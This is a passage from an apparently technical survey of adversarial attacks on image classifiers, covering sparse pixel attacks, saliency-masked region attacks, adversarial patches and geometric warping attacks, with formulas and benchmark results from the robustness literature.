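‖r‖₀ ≈ Σ rᵢ²/(rᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

This function counts a change of 0.5 as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Unlike the true count, it has a useful derivative. The derivative is largest for changes of about 0.02, where it is more than a thousand times its value at 0.5. Minimising the function therefore shrinks small changes towards zero and barely alters large ones.

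The attack adds this count, divided by the number of values in the image, to the positive part of the margin. It follows the gradient of the sum:

1. Take a step that lowers the sum, and clip the image to its allowed range.
2. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ back to zero.
3. Raise τ if the classifier is now wrong, and lower it if the label is still correct.
4. Save the image if it is misclassified and has fewer changed values than any earlier success.

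Step 2 is mainly what keeps the change sparse. When Cinà and colleagues tested the parts separately, the attack changed every value slightly if it used the smooth count alone. The search continues from each new image even if it is worse than the last, but step 4 keeps the best result found so far.

Cinà and colleagues count changed colour values rather than pixels. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, their σ-zero attack changed a median of 5 of the 150,528 colour values in an image. Its closest rival, which needs a misclassified image to start from, changed a median of 7 and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. In 2026 tests that limited how many pixels an attack could change, σ-zero was weaker than projected Sparse-PGD on most models, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

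### Searches that use scores

LocalSearch, which Nina Narodytska and Shiva Prasad Kasiviswanathan introduced in 2016, resembles greedy selection but chooses pixels by trying changes instead of using gradients. Like JSMA, it adds pixels until the label changes. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* quotes a success rate of 97.32% for LocalSearch on CIFAR-10, with an average of 38.4 pixels changed.

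Jiawei Su, Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai introduced the one-pixel attack in 2017. It sets the number of pixels in advance and searches for their positions and colours together, using differential evolution, described earlier for the score-based GreedyFool. Each candidate lists the coordinates and colours of all the pixels, and a new candidate replaces its parent only if it does better. The attack therefore doesn't fix one pixel before choosing the next, but it needs many queries.

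Modas and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on 100 images per classifier, adding pixels until it succeeded. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it needed a median of 0.2% of the pixels, or about 2, compared with about 13 for SparseFool, but it took 167 seconds per image compared with 0.7. On MNIST, it was slower than SparseFool and also changed more pixels, about 74 compared with 13. This may be because each extra pixel adds more numbers that the evolutionary search has to get right at the same time.

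CornerSearch, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, separates measuring the pixels from combining them. It first sets each pixel in turn to the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is either 0 or 1, and ranks these one-pixel changes by their effect on the logits. It then draws combinations of k changes from the top N, choosing the change at rank i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N²

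With N = 100, the top change is 199 times as likely to be picked as the last one. The attack tries 1,000 combinations of two changes for each target class and another 1,000 for an untargeted attack. It then tries combinations of three and so on, until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

CornerSearch has no acceptance rule because it doesn't build on earlier combinations. A bad draw therefore doesn't affect later ones, but the search also can't improve a combination that nearly worked. It ranks pixels by changing them individually on the clean image, so it can miss pixels that matter only together, like the two inputs of the AND gate described earlier.

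On the nine-class version of ImageNet, CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of images and changed a median of 50 pixels. SparseFool succeeded on every image but changed a median of 101 pixels. CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch's first stage takes 8,192 queries, and testing combinations of pixel changes can take another 490,000 if it has to go up to 50 pixels.

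Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the ranking altogether. Their attack starts with k random pixels, each set to a random extreme colour, and repeats three steps:

1. Remove a random group A from the pixel set M and add an equally large random group B from outside it, so that M′ = (M \ A) ∪ B.
2. Give each new pixel a random extreme colour, and query the classifier.
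3. Keep the new set if the loss has fallen. Otherwise go back to the old one.

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin. The swaps are large at first and shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack always uses its full budget of k pixels, so it doesn't search for the smallest possible set.

Unlike greedy selection, Sparse-RS proposes pixel swaps regardless of influence, then decides whether to keep each swap by measuring its actual effect. This effect includes any interaction between the new pixels and those already in the set. Sparse-RS can also remove a pixel that helped early on but no longer does. The robust accuracies below are for ordinary ImageNet classifiers and a budget of 50 pixels.

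| Attack | What it uses | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of JSMA | Gradients | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| PGD₀ | Gradients | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| CornerSearch | Scores | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 1.8% | 4.2% |

Sparse-RS was allowed 10,000 queries per image and CornerSearch 600,000. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image the classifier had labelled correctly, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. It searches randomly without a saliency map, yet it beat two attacks that use gradients. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD₀'s weakness to the discrete choice of pixels, which continuous optimisation handles poorly.

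*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) returns to a saliency map, ranking the pixels once by the gradient of the margin at the clean image. The gradients come from a substitute model because the attacker can't see the target's, so the attack needs more than the target's scores. An attacker with access to the target's gradients can use those instead.

GreedyPixel then works through the pixels in this order. Each channel may change by at most ε. For each pixel, the attack tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. It doesn't try smaller changes. To justify using only the largest changes, Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks that make small changes to every pixel, and found that 70.43% of the changes were at the limit.

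One pass of GreedyPixel over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, as many as the first stage of CornerSearch, and a pass over an ImageNet image takes 401,408. CornerSearch tests every pixel before it combines any, while GreedyPixel keeps successful changes as it goes, so each trial reflects the changes already made. Its margin can therefore never rise, and repeated passes lead to an image that no single-pixel change can improve, though changing two pixels together might. The order in which it tries pixels matters more with a small pixel budget, because the attack may use up the budget before it reaches the most useful pixels.

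Wang and colleagues recommend an adversarially trained substitute model, which gave a better order than an ordinary one in their tests. They argue that its gradients highlight edges and textures, where changes are also harder to notice.

### Searches that use only labels

Like the Boundary Attack, label-only pixel attacks start from an image that the classifier already mislabels. They then restore parts of the original. For a targeted attack, the starting image can be a photograph of the target class. A candidate z takes each value from one of the two images:

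zᵢ = xᵢ if the attack restores value i, and the starting image's value otherwise

The attack restores changed values to their originals and keeps a restoration only if the classifier still makes the required error. The number of changed values starts high and falls, which is the reverse of greedy selection.

Pointwise, from 2018, greedily tests which values it can restore, following a single sequence. SparseEvo, which Viet Quoc Vo, Ehsan Abbasnejad and Damith Ranasinghe published in 2022, instead evolves a population of masks that each record which values to restore, so it can compare different combinations.

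Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, argue that the best way to choose which pixels to restore varies during an attack. Early on, many of the altered pixels are unnecessary, so the attack can restore large groups at once. Later, a large group is likely to include pixels that must stay altered, and restoring them brings back the correct label. RLGPA uses reinforcement learning to decide how to form the groups and in what order to test them.

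A small neural network receives 56 numbers that describe the attack's progress, such as the share of changes left, the remaining query budget and the recent results of each option. It doesn't see the image. It chooses one of seven actions, each of which combines a group size with one of three orderings:

- "Primary" puts the smallest changes first.
- "Safe" forms random groups and starts with those that have the largest average change.
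- "Memory" starts with the groups whose values have most often been in successful restorations of this image.

A value's Memory score is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2), where a and b are the numbers of successful and failed restorations that have included it. The score starts at one half. Together, the scores form a saliency map built from labels alone, in which high scores mark the values that the attack probably does not need.

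A group contains 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the values that are still changed, rounded up. RLGPA tests up to 32 groups with one query each, keeps each restoration that preserves the error and undoes the others. It then forms new groups from the remaining changes and chooses again. The network's reward depends mainly on how many attempted restorations succeeded, with extra weight late in the attack. The network keeps what it has learned when the attack moves on to the next image.

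The table gives the median share of colour values still changed, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.59% | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 42.24% | 2.10% | 8.69% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 22.36% | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
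| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 74.64% | 2.75% | 1.16% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 65.64% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

RLGPA has the lowest share in every row except the targeted CIFAR-10 attack with 1,000 queries, where SparseEvo's is much lower. Zhou and colleagues attribute this exception to the network's learning during the run, but the group sizes may be a simpler explanation. If the starting image differs in all 3,072 values, RLGPA can restore at most 13 of them per query. It would need over 600 queries to reach SparseEvo's 2.10%, even if every restoration succeeded.

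The evidence that the network learns is strong. On 20 held-out images, the median number of changed values fell from 165 to 23 after the network was trained on 40 other images. But the learned schedule may not matter much. On 100 targeted CIFAR-10 images, the full system left a median of 24.5 values changed, while always choosing the Memory ordering with the middle group size left 25.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forming new groups after each decision mattered far more, as the median rose to 128 when the groups stayed fixed.

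### Why the standard test combines three attacks

Zhong and Liu's sparse-AutoAttack runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Once one attack causes an image to be misclassified, the later attacks skip that image.

The three attacks fail on different models. The following robust accuracies are for CIFAR-10 classifiers and a budget of 20 pixels.

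| Attacks used in training | Projected Sparse-PGD | Unprojected Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ2 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| ℓ1 | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |

Each of the three attacks is the strongest on a different classifier, and their combination is stronger than any single attack on every classifier. Using only Sparse-RS would overestimate the robust accuracy of the ℓ2-trained model by 5.6 percentage points.

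Including Sparse-RS in a robustness test guards against gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause gradient-based attacks to miss weaknesses that other searches can find. Sparse-RS avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients and keeps only the swaps that lower the loss. On a classifier trained against Sparse-PGD, the better version of Sparse-PGD left 81.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.8% for Sparse-RS.

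Sparse-PGD is more useful than Sparse-RS when queries are scarce or the image is large, because Sparse-RS's random swaps take a long time to find good pixels. On traffic signs scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, where an attack can change up to 600 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy to 18.0%, while both versions of Sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.3%.

The combination takes a lot of computation, up to 70,000 forward passes per image according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which counts each backward pass as two forward passes. That paper proposes a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, that both follows the gradient and checks the loss before keeping a step. None of the three attacks does both.

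## Confining the change to a salient region

Pixel attacks choose where to make each change during the search. Before searching, a region attack uses a saliency map to select an area, and it then changes only pixels inside that area. It usually makes faint changes to many of those pixels, as PGD does across a whole image.

### From a map to a mask

A mask M holds one number per pixel, 1 where the attack may change the image and 0 where it may not. The simplest way to make one is to apply a threshold t to the saliency score S:

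M(p) = 1 if S(p) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

A fixed threshold selects a larger region in some images than in others. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) keeps every pixel that a salient object detector scores at 0.1 or more, which comes to about 35% of an average ImageNet photograph. A quantile threshold keeps the area constant. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold at the 70% quantile of a class activation map, so the region is always the highest-scoring 30% of the image.

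Many attacks first group the pixels into regions such as grid blocks or superpixels. Grid blocks are easy to compute, but a block can straddle the edge of an object. Superpixels are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so their borders tend to follow the edges in the picture. SLIC, a common method for making superpixels, groups pixels by three colour values and two position coordinates.

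A mask can also hold values between 0 and 1, which makes it a smooth weight. Ho, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *SPARC*, give superpixel k the change

δ_k = B · w_k / n_k

where B is the total ℓ1 budget, w_k is the superpixel's share of the importance and n_k is its number of pixels. A superpixel with twice the importance receives twice the total change, whatever its size.

### The masked step

To confine PGD to a region, the attacker multiplies each update by the mask:

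x_new = Π( x_old + α · M ⊙ sign(∇L) )

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Where M is 0, the pixel keeps its original value, and where M is 1, the step is the same as before.

For faint changes, a linear approximation can be used to estimate how much the mask weakens the attack. If every value can change by up to ε, an attack on the whole image can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A masked attack can lower it by ε times the part of that sum inside the region. If the region covers 30% of the image and holds 60% of the total absolute gradient, the masked attack has 60% of the full attack's effect, and ε has to be 1.67 times as large to match it. Masking to a random set of pixels covering the same area would leave about 30% of the effect.

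A mask can't make the best possible attack stronger, because the unmasked attack could already make every change that the mask permits. It can help a search with few queries by leaving fewer places to try, and it may make the result harder to see. Faint changes work best where the gradient is largest, which may be away from the object.

### Searching the region with scores only

Saliency Attack is score-based. Inside the region that the detector marks out, each pixel value may stay as it is or change by exactly ε = 0.05, up or down. The search runs as follows:

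1. Resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels, split it into blocks of 16 by 16 and discard whatever lies outside the region.
2. Query the classifier twice for each block, once with the block raised by ε and once with it lowered, and record the better direction.
3. Keep the change to the block that lowers the margin most.
4. Split that block into four and test each quarter with the direction of its change reversed. If the best reversal lowers the margin further, keep it and split that quarter in the same way, down to single pixels.
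5. When no reversal helps, go back up a level and try the next best block.
6. Stop if the label changes or the queries run out. If the search ends without success, start again with blocks half as wide.

A block of four pixels shows why splitting helps. Suppose the margin is 1.0, and raising the four pixels by ε changes it by −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.3. Raising the whole block lowers the margin to 0.4. Lowering the fourth pixel by ε instead changes its contribution from +0.3 to −0.3, which brings the margin to −0.2, so the classifier mislabels the image.

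Splitting in this procedure reverses changes without removing them, so it makes each altered block more effective but not smaller. The attack changes few pixels because it adds blocks one at a time and stops as soon as the label changes.

### What the mask adds and what the search adds

Dai and colleagues compared their attack with two others that use only the classifier's scores. Square Attack changes random squares and keeps the changes that help. Parsimonious Attack moves every pixel value to one of its two limits and improves the pattern greedily. The researchers ran both attacks on an Inception-v3 classifier and 10,000 ImageNet images, with and without a mask that confined changes to the salient region.

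Dai and colleagues judged visibility mainly by most apparent distortion (MAD), a formula for comparing an altered image with the original. MAD measures detectable errors when the distortion is faint and how well the image content survives when it is strong, and it blends the two measures according to the quality of the image. Lower scores mean less visible changes. They chose MAD because, in an earlier study with human raters, it matched people's judgements more closely than the other measures tested. The results below are for a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

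| Attack | Success | Success with MAD of 30 or less | Pixels changed | Mean MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious, masked | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 45.4 |
| Square | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 57.7 |
| Square, masked | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 38.7 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 12.6 |

The mask lowers the success rate of each of the two older attacks by two to four percentage points and also lowers its mean MAD. With only 3,000 queries, the drop is larger for Square Attack, from 98.3% to 87.5%. The paper gives average query counts only for versions of its own attack, so it doesn't show how many queries the mask saves for the two older attacks.

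Dai and colleagues treat a MAD of 30 as the point below which people can hardly see a change. They chose this threshold by inspecting sample images at several scores, not by testing viewers. By this standard, the mask helps Square Attack but slightly hurts Parsimonious Attack, whose share of barely visible successes falls from 14.8% to 12.6%.

Most of Saliency Attack's advantage comes from its search, as a further test on 1,000 images shows.

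| Search and region | Success | Average queries | Pixels changed | Mean MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block splitting, salient region | 93.6% | 1,958 | 3.8% | 12.9 |
| Block splitting, whole image | 95.5% | 2,563 | 4.2% | 16.4 |
| Block splitting, outside the salient region | 78.2% | 3,128 | 6.5% | 21.6 |
| Simple greedy search, salient region | 56.0% | 2,727 | 4.7% | 12.9 |

Without a mask, the block search reduces MAD to 16.4, far below that of the other attacks. Adding the mask reduces MAD by another 3.5 points and the number of queries by about a quarter, but lowers the success rate by two points.

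The test did not include a random region of equal size as a control. The closest comparison is the area outside the salient region, which averages about 65% of the image. The attack did worse there despite having more room, so the detector seems to find useful places to attack.

### One change for each superpixel

The attack in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2020) changes only the salient region of an image and applies the same change to every pixel in a superpixel. According to Sang-yeong Lee's slides on the paper, the attack finds the region by thresholding a class activation map, generates the superpixels with SLIC, and merges neighbouring superpixels that look alike.

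The attacker then optimises one number n_k per superpixel instead of one per pixel. By the chain rule, leaving aside a final rescaling, its gradient is

∂L/∂n_k = Σ ∂L/∂x_i, over the pixels i of superpixel k that lie in the region

Gradients of opposite sign cancel in this sum. If four pixels have gradients of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, separate changes of size ε can raise the loss by 1.4ε, whereas a shared change raises it by only 0.2ε. As a result, the superpixel version of a single-step attack does worse than the ordinary one. With many steps, both versions fool a white-box ImageNet classifier nearly every time.

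In return, the superpixel attack better withstands image processing. Many simple defences smooth, shrink or compress an image before classifying it. Averaging two neighbouring pixels removes the change if they have changed by +8 and −8, but not if both have changed by +8. In one test, where the defence pooled each pixel with its neighbours in a 5-by-5 window, the superpixel attack still succeeded on 79.82% of images, compared with 30.38% for the pixel-by-pixel attack. The test used only images that the classifier labelled correctly after the same processing without an attack, so the processing alone doesn't explain the errors. Dong and colleagues also found that their attacked images were harder for steganalysis detectors to spot, and that merging similar superpixels reduced detection further.

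These comparisons change both the grouping and the region, so they don't show how much each contributes. According to Lee's slides, Dong and colleagues supported their choice of region by comparing foreground noise with background noise in parts of equal size, and found the foreground part more useful. This controls for area, but it doesn't compare the foreground with a random region, which would usually include some of the object.

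*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that using more superpixels makes an attack more effective but less robust. At the extreme, where every pixel is its own superpixel, the method becomes an ordinary masked attack.

SPARC lets attackers who see only the classifier's scores use superpixels. It hides random sets of superpixels, queries the classifier on each resulting image and rates each superpixel by the average score when it stays visible. It then alters the highest-rated superpixels in batches until the label changes. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries, including those used to rate the superpixels. Ho and colleagues report a success rate of 87.5% for Saliency Attack. However, SPARC limits the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes of the change, while Saliency Attack limits the change to each pixel value, so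 the two rates aren't for changes of equal size.

An average of 72 queries in total allows only a few dozen random maskings, so the ratings must be noisy. Ho and colleagues didn't test the same attack on randomly chosen superpixels, so it is unclear how much the ratings help. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a success rate of 65.7% after 1,614 queries on average.

### How far the region can shrink

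In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) masked everything except a central square, rather than using a saliency map to choose the region. They applied three white-box attacks to 50 ImageNet images: the fast gradient sign method (a single full-size PGD step), PGD itself, and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

They describe their mask setting as the fraction of pixels that the attack may change, but their results suggest that it was the square's side as a fraction of the image's side. The single-step attack changes every permitted value by about the same amount, so its average change over the image should shrink in proportion to the region's area. At a setting of 0.25 it shrank by 93.71%, which matches a 75-by-75-pixel square in their 299-by-299 images. The other two settings fit squares with sides of 225 and 151 pixels. The smallest region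 therefore covered about 6% of the image rather than a quarter.

| Mask setting | Area implied | Single step | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 26% | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 22% | 36% | 72% |

The columns use different measures of success. Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD had to change the label, while the single step only had to halve the classifier's confidence in its original label, so its fall from 76% to 22% doesn't measure misclassification. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack falls the least, probably because the attack has no fixed limit per value and can compensate with larger changes. At the smallest setting, the range of its changes more than doubled.

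With 50 images, each image counts for two percentage points, so the ups and downs in the last column mean little. Reddy and Gujral also always kept the square at the centre. Photographers usually put the subject there, but the results show only the effect of a smaller area because Reddy and Gujral didn't test a square of equal size elsewhere.

In *DDSA*, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to choose the pixels and varied the share that the attack could change. They wanted robustness tests to take less computation, so their system also skips images whose class doesn't matter to the user. The success rates below are for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes.

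| Attack | Images | All pixels | 60% of pixels | 40% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | CIFAR-10 | 84.36% | 80.88% | 76.06% |
| PGD, 60 steps | CIFAR-10 | 99.87% | 99.51% | 98.64% |
| Single step | Fashion-MNIST | 78.52% | 78.14% | 76.25% |
| PGD, 60 steps | Fashion-MNIST | 89.11% | 85.89% | 83.11% |

The 98.64% is less impressive than it looks because 40% of a CIFAR-10 image is still about 410 pixels. The classifiers also had no special protection, and the unmasked attack almost never failed, so it may have been stronger than it needed to be. This is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state how far each pixel value could change.

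Hu and colleagues compared their chosen pixels with equal numbers of random pixels, which is closer to the right control than anything in the other mask studies here. The chosen pixels gave a higher loss at every coverage level. But the comparison measured only loss, not success rate, and a higher loss doesn't help the attacker once an image is misclassified. Scattered random pixels also share less of an object mask's structure than a connected random region would.

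### Attacks that leave the object alone

If an attack had to hit the salient object, changes elsewhere would fail. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested this with a patch of visible noise, 42 by 42 pixels, which covers about 2% of an Inception-v3 input. They placed it near a corner, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. The patch δ replaces what was there:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

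Gradient steps on δ raise the target class's logit and lower the logit of the class the network currently predicts. A patch made for one image and one location stopped working when it was moved by one pixel. Patches meant for reuse were therefore trained with a random training image and a random location at every step. One patch was made for each of 14 target classes and placed in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

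| Values allowed in the patch | Original label lost | Target became the label |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pixel values | 78.9% | 74.1% |
| Any value | 100% | 89% |

Only the first row describes images that a file can store. That row still shows that an attacker who can see the gradients can usually fool this network by changing only the corner of the picture.

Karmon and colleagues then checked whether gradients could be used to locate the patch. They took gradient steps over the whole image to undo the error and looked for the 42-by-42 square with the most activity. The top square overlapped the patch in at most 0.7% of cases when they ranked squares by largest single value, and in at most 5.4% when they ranked them by total activity. A randomly placed square would overlap it about 2.7% of the time. The gradients were therefore a poor guide to the patch's location, even though the patch had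 caused the error.

An attack can reduce the margin by weakening the evidence for the true class or by adding evidence for another. Xu and colleagues measured the two effects separately in attacks that could change the whole image. They removed the change from one block of 13 by 13 pixels at a time and recorded how far the true class's logit rose and how far the target's fell. In an image of a Japanese spaniel altered to be classified as a bullfrog, the changes that suppressed "spaniel" were on the dog's face, while those that promoted "bullfrog" were where the network's activation map for that class was strongest. A saliency map of the true class shows where an attack can weaken evidence, but a patch can add evidence for another class almost anywhere.

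Changing the object itself matters more when the attacker can change only a few pixels. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) tested such attacks on ImageNet. Their success rate fell by about 6% when they were confined to the foreground and by 58% when they were confined to the background. When an attacker can change many pixels, changing the background is often enough to cause misclassification. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes a score-based attack that changed only pixels outside the object's bounding box. It succeeded on 90.1% to 94.7% of images across three networks, though it needed more queries than an attack on the whole image. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), PGD on the background cut the average confidence in the correct class from 0.71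 to 0.0002. That test used few images, and its automatic bounding boxes missed parts of some objects.

An attacker therefore doesn't have to alter the salient object. Targeting it helps when the attack can change only a few pixels or make only a few queries, but matters much less when the attack can change most of the background slightly or one corner drastically.

The argument that changes are harder to see in the salient region is also weaker than Saliency Attack's results suggest. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues for changing the background instead, because people look at the foreground and are less likely to find a background change suspicious. The attack outside the bounding box also produced less visual distortion than the attack on the whole image. Similarly, *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization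 in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that an attack puts more of its change in the background when it limits a learned measure of perceived difference instead of the ℓ2 size. But statistical detectors can easily find noise in smooth backgrounds, which is one reason Dong and colleagues avoided such backgrounds. The better region may depend on whether a person or a program inspects the image.

The second object in the images that Jiang and colleagues generated, which they call a carrier, sits in the background to protect the subject's appearance. Their masks decide where it goes but don't confine the attack, because the classifier's gradient guides the generation of the whole image. Each step has a fixed overall size, so the subject's share of it is

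‖g_S‖ / √( ‖g_S‖² + ‖g_C‖² + ‖g_R‖² )

where g_S, g_C and g_R are the parts of the gradient on the subject, the carrier and the rest. If the subject's part has length 3 and the rest has length 4, the subject's share is 3/5, or 0.6. A carrier with a gradient of length 12 reduces it to 3/13, or 0.23.

In a test with strong guidance, every attack reached its target class on the network that supplied the gradients, with or without a carrier. The subject's similarity to its original, on a scale where 1 means no change, was 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 or 0.98 with one, depending on the method. These carriers belonged to the target class, so the classifier's label matched something in the picture and was arguably not an error. Other versions used carriers from a different class and still reached the target on most images when the attack started from a finished picture.

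Jiang and colleagues painted the carrier white in 1,130 successful images from one of their methods to see how much the attacks depended on it. The classifier stopped giving the target label in 597 of them, or 52.8%. In the other 533, the changes to the subject and the rest of the background were enough to produce the target label.

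## Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

The attacks described so far change pixel values. A geometric attack instead moves the original image's colours to slightly different places, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched a little.

### Displacement fields and bilinear sampling

A displacement field gives every pixel of the altered image two numbers, a horizontal shift Δu and a vertical shift Δv. To fill in the pixel at (u, v), the attack reads the original image at (u + Δu, v + Δv). That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it, which is called bilinear sampling:

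x′(u, v) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |u + Δu − u_q|) · (1 − |v + Δv − v_q|)

Here q runs over the four pixels, and (u_q, v_q) is the position of each.

Suppose a grey pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour has the value 0.9. If a warp makes the first pixel sample the image 0.3 of a pixel to its right, its new value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If the neighbour's value had also been 0.2, the first pixel would not have changed. Warps therefore have a strong effect at sharp edges and a weak one in flat areas, as *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) points out.

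Each new pixel value lies between the values it mixes, so the image stays valid without clipping. The attacker can also compute how the margin changes with each displacement by multiplying the margin's gradient at a pixel by the slope of the image there, which makes gradient-based searches possible.

### Why the usual sizes misjudge a warp

Suppose a 224-by-224-pixel image has a vertical edge between black and white running down its full height. Shifting the image sideways by 0.3 of a pixel changes each of the 224 pixels along the edge by 0.3 of the full brightness range, or about 76 levels out of 255. That is almost ten times the common limit of 8 levels, but a person would see at most a slightly softer edge. Shifting the image by one whole pixel turns those pixels from black to white, the largest possible ℓ∞ change.

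The ℓ0 size can be just as misleading. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel reverses all 50,176 pixel values, but the picture looks the same. In a smooth sky whose brightness rises by 0.001 per pixel, a shift of three pixels changes each value by only 0.003, less than one brightness level.

Geometric attacks therefore measure the size of the displacement field, for example by the furthest that any pixel moves. This isn't a distance between images either, because two fields of different sizes can produce the same image, as Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) note in *ADef*. This happens, for example, when the fields differ only in an area of uniform colour.

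### stAdv: a smooth field found by optimisation

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced stAdv, a white-box, targeted attack. It searches for the field f that minimises

max( max_{j≠t} z_j(x_f) − z_t(x_f), 0 ) + τ · Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

Here x_f is the warped image, t is the target class and q runs over the pixels next to p. The first part reaches zero once the target has the highest logit. The second part penalises differences in movement between neighbouring pixels. Its weight, τ, was 0.05 in the main experiments.

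If two neighbouring pixels have displacements of (0.3, 0) and (−0.1, 0.3), their term in the sum is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. If both move by (0.3, 0), the term is zero. The penalty is therefore lower for smooth warps, but it doesn't limit how far pixels move, since shifting the whole picture by any distance adds nothing to the sum.

stAdv reached its target on at least 99.95% of images for three MNIST networks, and on 99.56% and 98.84% for two CIFAR-10 networks. Because the attack has no hard limit, these rates mean little without evidence about how the images look. Xiao and colleagues also tested the attack on networks that had undergone adversarial training with PGD. The table gives success rates.

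| Network | Single step | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

The other attacks had to stay within the ℓ∞ limit used in the networks' training, so the comparison favours stAdv. But the figures probably understate what a warp can do, because Xiao and colleagues seem to have made the images using ordinary networks and then tested them on the defended ones. When Jordan and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network directly, with horizontal and vertical shifts of at most 1.6 pixels, its accuracy fell from 81.28% to 14.02%.

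Studies disagree on whether people notice the warping. Xiao and colleagues showed people an original image and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 answers from 93 people, they chose the warped version 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell the difference. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave more than 20 participants up to 100 seconds per image, let them zoom in and asked whether it was the same as the original. Participants reported a change in more than 90% of their answers about stAdv images.

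The two studies addressed different questions. A slightly bent lamp post can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original when someone has time to compare them. The warps may also have differed in strength, because Xiao and colleagues tuned τ to find small deformations for their ImageNet images.

### ADef: the smallest step to the boundary

ADef, which Alaifari and colleagues developed independently, adapts DeepFool to displacement fields. Let f be the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the true class, so that f is negative until the attack succeeds. For a small field τ (here the name of the field, not stAdv's weight), ADef uses the approximation

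f(x_τ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_p D(p) · τ(p)

D(p) is the classifier's gradient at pixel p times the slope of the image there, summed over the colour channels. Many fields would bring the right-hand side to zero. ADef picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 size:

τ(p) = −f(x) · D(p) / Σ_q |D(q)|²

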